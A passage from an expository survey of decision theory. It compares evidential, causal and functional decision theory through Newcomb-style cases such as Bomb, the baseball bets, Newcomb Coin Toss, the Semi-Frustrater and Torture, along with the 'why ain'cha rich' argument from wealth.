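An evidentialist pays. Given the letter, paying means that there are certainly no termites and refusing means that there certainly are, so paying is much better news. But her willingness to pay doesn't reduce the number of infested houses, and it costs her $1,000 whenever her house is sound. Causalists and followers of FDT both refuse.

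The averages in the table cover everyone who has heard the rumour, whether or not they receive a letter. Among people who receive one, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000, so an evidentialist could ask the refusers why they aren't rich. Similarly, among people who see a full box in the open-box problem, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. Followers of FDT come out ahead only if the averages also include people who receive no letter or see an empty box. Ahmed has a principled reason to reject such averages, because he counts only what an agent can foresee on her evidence when she chooses.

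### Fair problems

No theory can do best in every conceivable problem, because someone could always set out to punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. A problem is unfair if a mind-reader gives a million dollars to anyone who follows EDT, or only to people who choose an option because it comes first in the alphabet. They say Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to choices.

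This is a good answer to the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. It also distinguishes Newcomb's problem from Wells's Bluecomb, where the money depends on eye colour. Wells's brain scan is harder to classify. If the scan detects a property that only tends to accompany one-boxing, as the lesion accompanies smoking, then FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. It recommends one-boxing only if the scan tracks the agent's decision procedure.

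Yudkowsky and Soares's fairness condition is less effective against the opportunity reply, which holds that two-boxers had less to choose from. A problem can meet the condition even if the opaque box is already empty when a two-boxer chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that it is a mistake to imagine her choosing differently while the prediction stays the same, but FDT and CDT disagree about exactly that claim.

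Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their example of an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but Fiona is always punished, while followers of other theories may not be. Intuitively this is unfair to her, and the right comparison would punish a causalist for acting as a copy of himself does. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to make that adjustment in general, but they report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

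### Good dispositions and rational acts

Before FDT had its name, Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, used the open-box version of Newcomb's problem to discredit the argument from wealth. He wrote that "insane people will end up richer" than causalists and evidentialists alike, and he thought this was hardly a reason to call the insane more rational, even though everyone can foresee it. (He also described a series of baseball bets on which causalists foreseeably beat evidentialists.) Functional decision theorists agree with him about who gets rich with open boxes but deny that those people are insane. The example is therefore awkward for an evidentialist who relies on the argument from wealth, but it can't persuade someone who already accepts what Arntzenius considers absurd.

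A deeper objection is that functional decision theorists confuse a disposition worth having with an act worth doing. All sides agree that agents who can bind themselves to one-boxing before the prediction benefit from doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Causalists reject this step. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Joyce and Simon Burgess accept that what is rational can change once the prediction has been made. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to keep the word "rational" for procedures that recommend their own continued use.

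Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines a defence of standard decision theory by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They held that bad results don't count against a theory if they befall only agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham shows that this would help EDT more than CDT. If the boxes are open, an evidentialist who could bind herself would commit to one-boxing before looking, and would get rich. But if the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, a causalist who could bind herself would see no point in doing so, because it would come too late to influence him, and she would stay poor.

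Meacham rejects the defence anyway. To say that an agent would do well if she could bind herself is only to say that she would do well in some other situation. He describes a rule for agents who can't, which he named cohesive decision theory in the version published in 2010. Let a strategy S assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its value is:

Σ P₀(w | S) · u₀(w)

Here w ranges over possible worlds, and P₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities, from before she learned anything about her situation. (This is the evidential version. A causal version replaces the conditional probability with the probability that S would bring w about.) She should perform whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present problem, even if she never made any commitment. Someone might ask why she should act on her old probabilities now. Meacham replies that this objection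 assumes that standard decision theory is right about what is reasonable. He doesn't claim that his rule is correct, and he considers it a drawback of the evidential version that it recommends one-boxing with open boxes. Functional decision theorists present that same result as an advantage of their theory.

### Schwarz's review

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which considers a woman who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and no similar situation will arise again. FDT advises her not to pay, since people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane because she has already received the threat and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove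 its verdict from neutral premises.

Schwarz also disputes that FDT's followers do better. Among people who face the blackmailer, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT has the advantage only if one counts the threats its followers never receive. He agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count them, but he would rather build a causalist who is proud enough to hate giving in, or who cares about other people. Such an agent would resist blackmail and cooperate with her twin without any change to CDT.

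Schwarz also describes a case called Procreation. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the son might never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives here than causalists. In the discussion under *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, one reader counts procreating as the winning choice. The disagreement is again about whom to include, since Schwarz compares people who exist, while a defender of FDT would also count the sons who were never born.

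Schwarz's most technical objection is to the second step of FDT's reasoning. What a procedure outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact. If Fiona's procedure outputs "one-box", then supposing that it outputs "two-box" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 have a different sum. If anything follows from a contradiction, as in mathematics, the supposition would imply that the box is both empty and full. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general theory of such suppositions and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible, and that an agent only needs to work out how a predictor would respond to a different output. That seems enough for the standard cases, where the predictor's response is stipulated, but it is less reassuring when the predictor's method only partly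 resembles the agent's own.

### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* introduced a case called Bomb, which many critics regard as decisive. Elias Schmied gives a simplified version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. If she takes the right-hand box, it will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. If she takes the left-hand box, which contains a live bomb, she will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there if and only if he expected her to take the right-hand box on seeing it. His error rate was one in a trillion trillion.

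FDT tells her to take the left box, even though it contains the bomb. If her procedure's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb in that box, and she would have no glitter to clean up. If cleaning up the glitter is as bad for her as losing $100, "left" is the better output unless burning to death is worse for her than losing $100 trillion trillion.

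Bomb is a fair problem by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, and the comparison of averages strongly favours FDT. Out of every trillion trillion people disposed to take the left-hand box, about one burns to death and the rest avoid the $100 fee for the right-hand box. If foreseeable averages settled what is rational, Bomb should be a more convincing case for FDT than Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is far less reliable. Most people find it less convincing, presumably because the agent can see that she is the exception. A defender can insist that she should still follow the policy that was best before she saw the bomb, but the value of that policy doesn't answer the critic's question about whether the act itself is rational.

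*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* sides with the critic and argues that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable. One reader replied that this wins the argument by definition. As a compromise, Schmied suggests that people commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and regard this as loyalty to their past selves instead of as a theory of rational choice. Someone who kept the commitment would act as FDT recommends, even in Bomb. A causalist could accept the proposal without giving up CDT, since she already agrees that binding oneself before a prediction is beneficial. She could treat the wealth of one-boxers as a reason to make the commitment and still deny that it makes the later act rational.

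## Cases designed to compare the theories on equal terms

Wells thinks that wealth can be good evidence of rationality. He describes a game, Coin Toss, in which a fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. A player may take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Watson always takes it for free and gains $1,000 a month on average, while Dudley always buys it and loses $2,000 a month on average. They have the same opportunities, since Dudley gets the cheque as often as Watson does, and Dudley is poorer because he pays for a box he could take for free.

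EDT and CDT both recommend taking the box for free, so we can't use Coin Toss to decide between them. Several philosophers have looked for an equally fair game in which evidentialists and causalists choose differently.

### Betting on baseball

Arntzenius proposed an early case of this kind. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, a bettor must bet on one of the teams. She wins $1 or loses $2 if she backs the Yankees, and wins $2 or loses $1 if she backs the Red Sox. Just before she chooses, a perfect predictor of her choices and the games' results tells her whether she will win her bet.

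An evidentialist backs the Red Sox whatever the announcement, because that bet wins her $2 rather than $1 if she is going to win, and loses her $1 rather than $2 if she is going to lose. But the Red Sox lose nine games in ten. A causalist reasons that the announcement by itself is not evidence about which team will win, so she still backs the Yankees.

| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average per game |
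|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Yankees | Gains $1 (90% of games) | Loses $2 (10% of games) | Gains $0.70 |
| Always backs the Red Sox | Gains $2 (10% of games) | Loses $1 (90% of games) | Loses $0.70 |

The first of Ahmed and Price's two objections is that the example is subtly incoherent. They draw on Michael Dummett's argument, from his work on backward causation, that nobody can coherently believe both that she can bring about an earlier event and that she can find out before acting, whatever she intends, whether it happened. The bettor's beliefs are similarly hard to combine. She thinks the Yankees will probably win however she bets, but once she hears "you will win", she is certain that whichever team she backs will win.

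Ahmed and Price also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. Wells agrees, and explains that the example mixes two perspectives. Before the announcement, the bettor expects to do worse by backing the Red Sox, but EDT doesn't yet recommend backing them. EDT recommends it only after the announcement, when she expects to do better that way. As the table shows, among people who hear the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox end up $1 better off. They do worse overall only because they hear bad news nine times as often as those who back the Yankees.

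This defence resembles the causalist's opportunity reply, which compares people whose opaque boxes have the same contents. The evidentialist can answer that the cases differ because the bettor has heard the announcement, while the agent in Newcomb's problem hasn't seen inside the box. This answer relies on Ahmed's standard of what is foreseeable, which Schwarz thinks already assumes EDT.

The causalist's winnings are also in doubt. Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that she has no credences about which bet she will make. Wells drops this assumption and considers Casey, his two-boxer, as a reflective agent who knows which decision theory she will later follow. If she hears "you will lose", she infers that whichever team she expects to back will lose, so CDT tells her to back the other one. Backing the Yankees has the higher causal expected value only if she thinks their chance of winning is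 above 2/3. After this announcement, that chance equals the chance that she will back the Red Sox. So she cannot foresee that she will always follow CDT by backing the Yankees.

Wells adds an option to pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series. Eva, his one-boxer, pays it and then backs the Yankees in every game. Casey does the same, so neither ends up richer.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

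Wells wanted a case in which the causalist's advice is stable. He begins with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. If Eva looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. With a 90% reliable predictor, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. At any lower fee she still ends up richer on average than Casey, absurd as the payment may seem, because the predictor still favours people who take one box.

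In Newcomb Coin Toss, Wells gives Eva a similar reason to avoid information but lets a fair coin settle the money. The box again holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent may take it for free or buy it for $3,000. After the coin has landed, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy the box, and sets a light accordingly:

| | Box holds the cheque | Box holds the invoice |
|---|---|---|
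| He predicts she will take it for free | Light on | He tosses a coin for on or off |
| He predicts she will buy it | He tosses a coin for on or off | Light off |

At the first stage, the agent either looks at the light or pays $2,000 to go ahead without seeing it. At the second stage, she buys the box or takes it for free.

Suppose Eva looks and finds the light on. If she buys the box, the predictor foresaw it, and the light could then be on only if the box holds the cheque. If she takes it for free, there is a 1/3 chance that the box holds the invoice. Suppose instead that the light is off. Taking the box for free would now mean that it certainly holds the invoice, while buying it would leave a 1/3 chance of the cheque. With a perfect predictor, the evidential expected values are:

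| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Before looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

So Eva will buy the box whichever way the light turns out. But before she looks, she would much rather take it for free, since the chance of a cheque is then 1/2 whatever she does. She is reflective, so she knows that if she looks, she will buy the box and lose $2,000 on average. If she pays the $2,000 fee, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so she pays. Wells shows that the same reasoning holds with a predictor who is 99% reliable.

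Casey looks at the light and takes the box for free whatever the light indicates about the contents, because buying it would leave her $3,000 worse off either way. She gains $1,000 a month on average, while Eva loses $1,000.

As in the baseball case, buyers do better than non-buyers within each group of people who see the light in the same state, but worse overall. Eva can't use Ahmed and Price's second objection here, though, because she pays the fee before she looks and can already foresee the loss. Casey's advice is also stable, since taking the box for free is better for her whatever she believes about its contents. Wells concludes that EDT gives irrational advice and asks evidentialists, "when it's fair, why ya poor?" His case doesn't contradict Lewis's proof, because nobody in it gets a large reward in advance for a particular choice.

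### Could Eva bind herself?

An evidentialist might answer that Eva loses money only because she can't commit to a plan in advance. Looking at the light and then taking the box for free would have the highest evidential expected value, so she would choose that plan if she could be sure of carrying it out.

Wells agrees that Eva would do as well as Casey if she could write her choices on a card and watch from a soundproof cell while someone else carried them out. But in his version she has to make the second choice herself, and she has strong evidence that she will then do whatever she considers rational. He holds that a plan is an option for an agent only if she is certain she would carry it out if she tried. Eva isn't certain of this, so the plan isn't one of her options.

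The evidentialist could then blame the inability to bind oneself instead of EDT, which is the defence by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that Meacham criticised. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, so this inability can't explain why Eva does worse. He allows that it may be unfair to blame one theory for a bad result that no theory can avoid without binding, but CDT avoids this result without it. He adds that if Eva could arrange to follow CDT throughout the game, EDT would recommend doing so, even though she expects to stay rational, forget nothing and keep the same values.

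### Do Eva and Casey face the same problem?

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which evidentialists end up poorer than causalists on equal terms. He distinguishes four problems that Wells's example might describe and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though they typically also have better opportunities.

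Isaacs and Levinstein side with Ahmed, objecting that Wells's case depends on Eva and Casey having different credences about what they will do. Eva expects to buy the box if she looks, while Casey expects to take it for free. As Weatherson notes, a causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before the second stage would also pay the fee. Eva therefore pays as a sensible response to a belief that Casey doesn't share.

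Weatherson nevertheless thinks the criticism is unfair to Wells, because one-boxers and two-boxers also have different credences about the opaque box. If such differences make the comparison unfair, they also undermine the original argument from wealth. The evidentialist can try to distinguish the two cases. Eva and Casey would calculate the same evidential expected values in Newcomb's problem, but in Newcomb Coin Toss the same formula makes looking at the light worth −$2,000 to Eva and $1,000 to Casey.

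That difference is real, and it supports Ahmed on whether Eva's payment was rational given what she expected to do next, but it helps him less on which theory a person does better to follow. Eva follows EDT, so she correctly expects to buy the box. If a comparison has to give her Casey's beliefs about the second stage, it no longer measures what following EDT through both stages costs her.

### A case against causal expected value

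Ahmed also argues that in one case causalists end up poorer despite having the same opportunities. Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, offer a case of this kind.

In the Semi-Frustrater, the agent presses either a white button or a black one, with either hand, and gets whatever is in the box of that colour. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A predictor has put the money in the box she expected the agent not to choose. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. But the predictor scanned only half of the agent's brain, so she is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

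Whichever box holds the money, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. A person who maximises causal expected value will therefore always use her right hand. People who do this find the $100 only one time in ten, so they average $15, including the extra $5. People who use their left hand find it half the time and average $50. Everyone has the chance to win $105, so the poorer group can't say that the predictor offered them less.

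The right-hander can't even tell from her calculation how badly she will do. Let p be her probability that the money is in the white box. A right-handed press is worth $100 × p + $5 on the white button and $100 × (1 − p) + $5 on the black, so at least one of them is worth $55 or more. But if she settles on white, she should then think there is a 90% chance that the money is in the black box, which makes white worth $15 and black $95. If she switches to black, the same reasoning favours white.

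Spencer and Wells's envelope game has a similar structure. The causal expected values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more, which is more than the $40 in the envelope. But a person who takes a box will usually find it empty.

Spencer and Wells conclude that it is irrational to press with the right hand, even though doing so pays $5 more whichever button is pressed. They think an agent must maximise causal expected value only when she has stable access to it, the condition they use in their Objective Argument. Two-boxers meet this condition, unlike right-handers. A stricter causalist could insist that every left-handed press wastes $5. But she can't say that right-handers end up poorer because they had worse opportunities, since most of them could have had $105 by pressing the other button.

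### Paying for bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein find neither earlier case against EDT persuasive. They find it odd that Arntzenius's predictor announces whether bets will win, and that his argument applies only to long-run averages. They also think that paying to avoid information before a later choice serves a reasonable purpose, which is to prevent a choice the agent already expects to regret. Their own case, Torture, removes that purpose.

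John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. He first goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes green for heads or red for tails, with a 10% chance of the wrong colour. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory. He is certain he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he has just seen a red light.

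If John doesn't pay, he should have a credence of 0.9 that he will be tortured. If he does pay, he may be in the second round and seeing red only because he paid in the first. The red light is then weaker evidence of tails, so his credence that he will be tortured falls to about 0.867. Since he cares far more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar, he should pay according to EDT.

In a group of 2,000 prisoners in John's position, half face torture. If none of them pays, the doomed prisoners see 1,800 red lights over the two rounds and the others see 200, so the doomed prisoners see 90% of the red lights. If all of them pay, each group sees 90 more, and the doomed prisoners' share falls to 1,890 out of 2,180, or about 86.7%. The captors torture 1,000 people either way. Paying costs each prisoner $1 or $2 and only adds red lights, which makes each red light weaker evidence that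 the prisoner who sees it will be tortured.

Some philosophers would question the credences in this version because they hold that seeing red now tells John only that he sees red at least once. On that view, paying doesn't lower his credence in torture. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore add a second coin toss to decide which of the two lights is bright and which is dim. John can then never have the same experience twice, so all the main views about such evidence yield 0.9 and 0.867. For readers who think memory loss is itself a defect of rationality, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest using twins who are sure to choose alike.

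Isaacs and Levinstein then turn Ahmed and Price's argument from wealth against EDT. People who refuse to pay foreseeably do better on average, yet EDT recommends paying. An evidentialist could reply by counting red-light sightings instead of prisoners, since torture follows a smaller share of sightings among payers. This fits Ahmed's rule of judging by the agent's evidence at the time. But the payments create the extra sightings that lower the share, which makes the rule much harder to accept here than in the baseball case. CDT and FDT both advise John to keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that an evidentialist might avoid paying by also requiring that a choice still look best once she has made it, but they doubt that such requirements are defensible.

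### A case against the argument itself

Weatherson describes a game in which EDT foreseeably does worse than some versions of CDT. The player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who can't see the coin, but has accurately predicted her strategy, then guesses how it landed. After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, EDT recommends "Down" because it brings her 44 units of utility, compared with an average of 34 after tails if she always says "Up". But this strategy lets the demon guess correctly every time, and she averages only 42 over the whole game. A version of CDT that Gallow defends recommends "Up" after tails as well. The demon then has to guess at random, and the player averages 127, largely because she gets 400 whenever the coin lands heads and he guesses tails.

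Ahmed's complaint about Wells doesn't apply to this game, because followers of both theories have the same beliefs when they see tails. An evidentialist can still reply that "Down" foreseeably pays more once she has seen tails, and that the average of 127 includes games in which the coin landed heads. Weatherson doesn't think the game refutes EDT. He points out that evidentialists would have the higher average if the prize of 400 were below 60, even though that prize doesn't affect what either theory advises after tails, the only point at which their advice differs.
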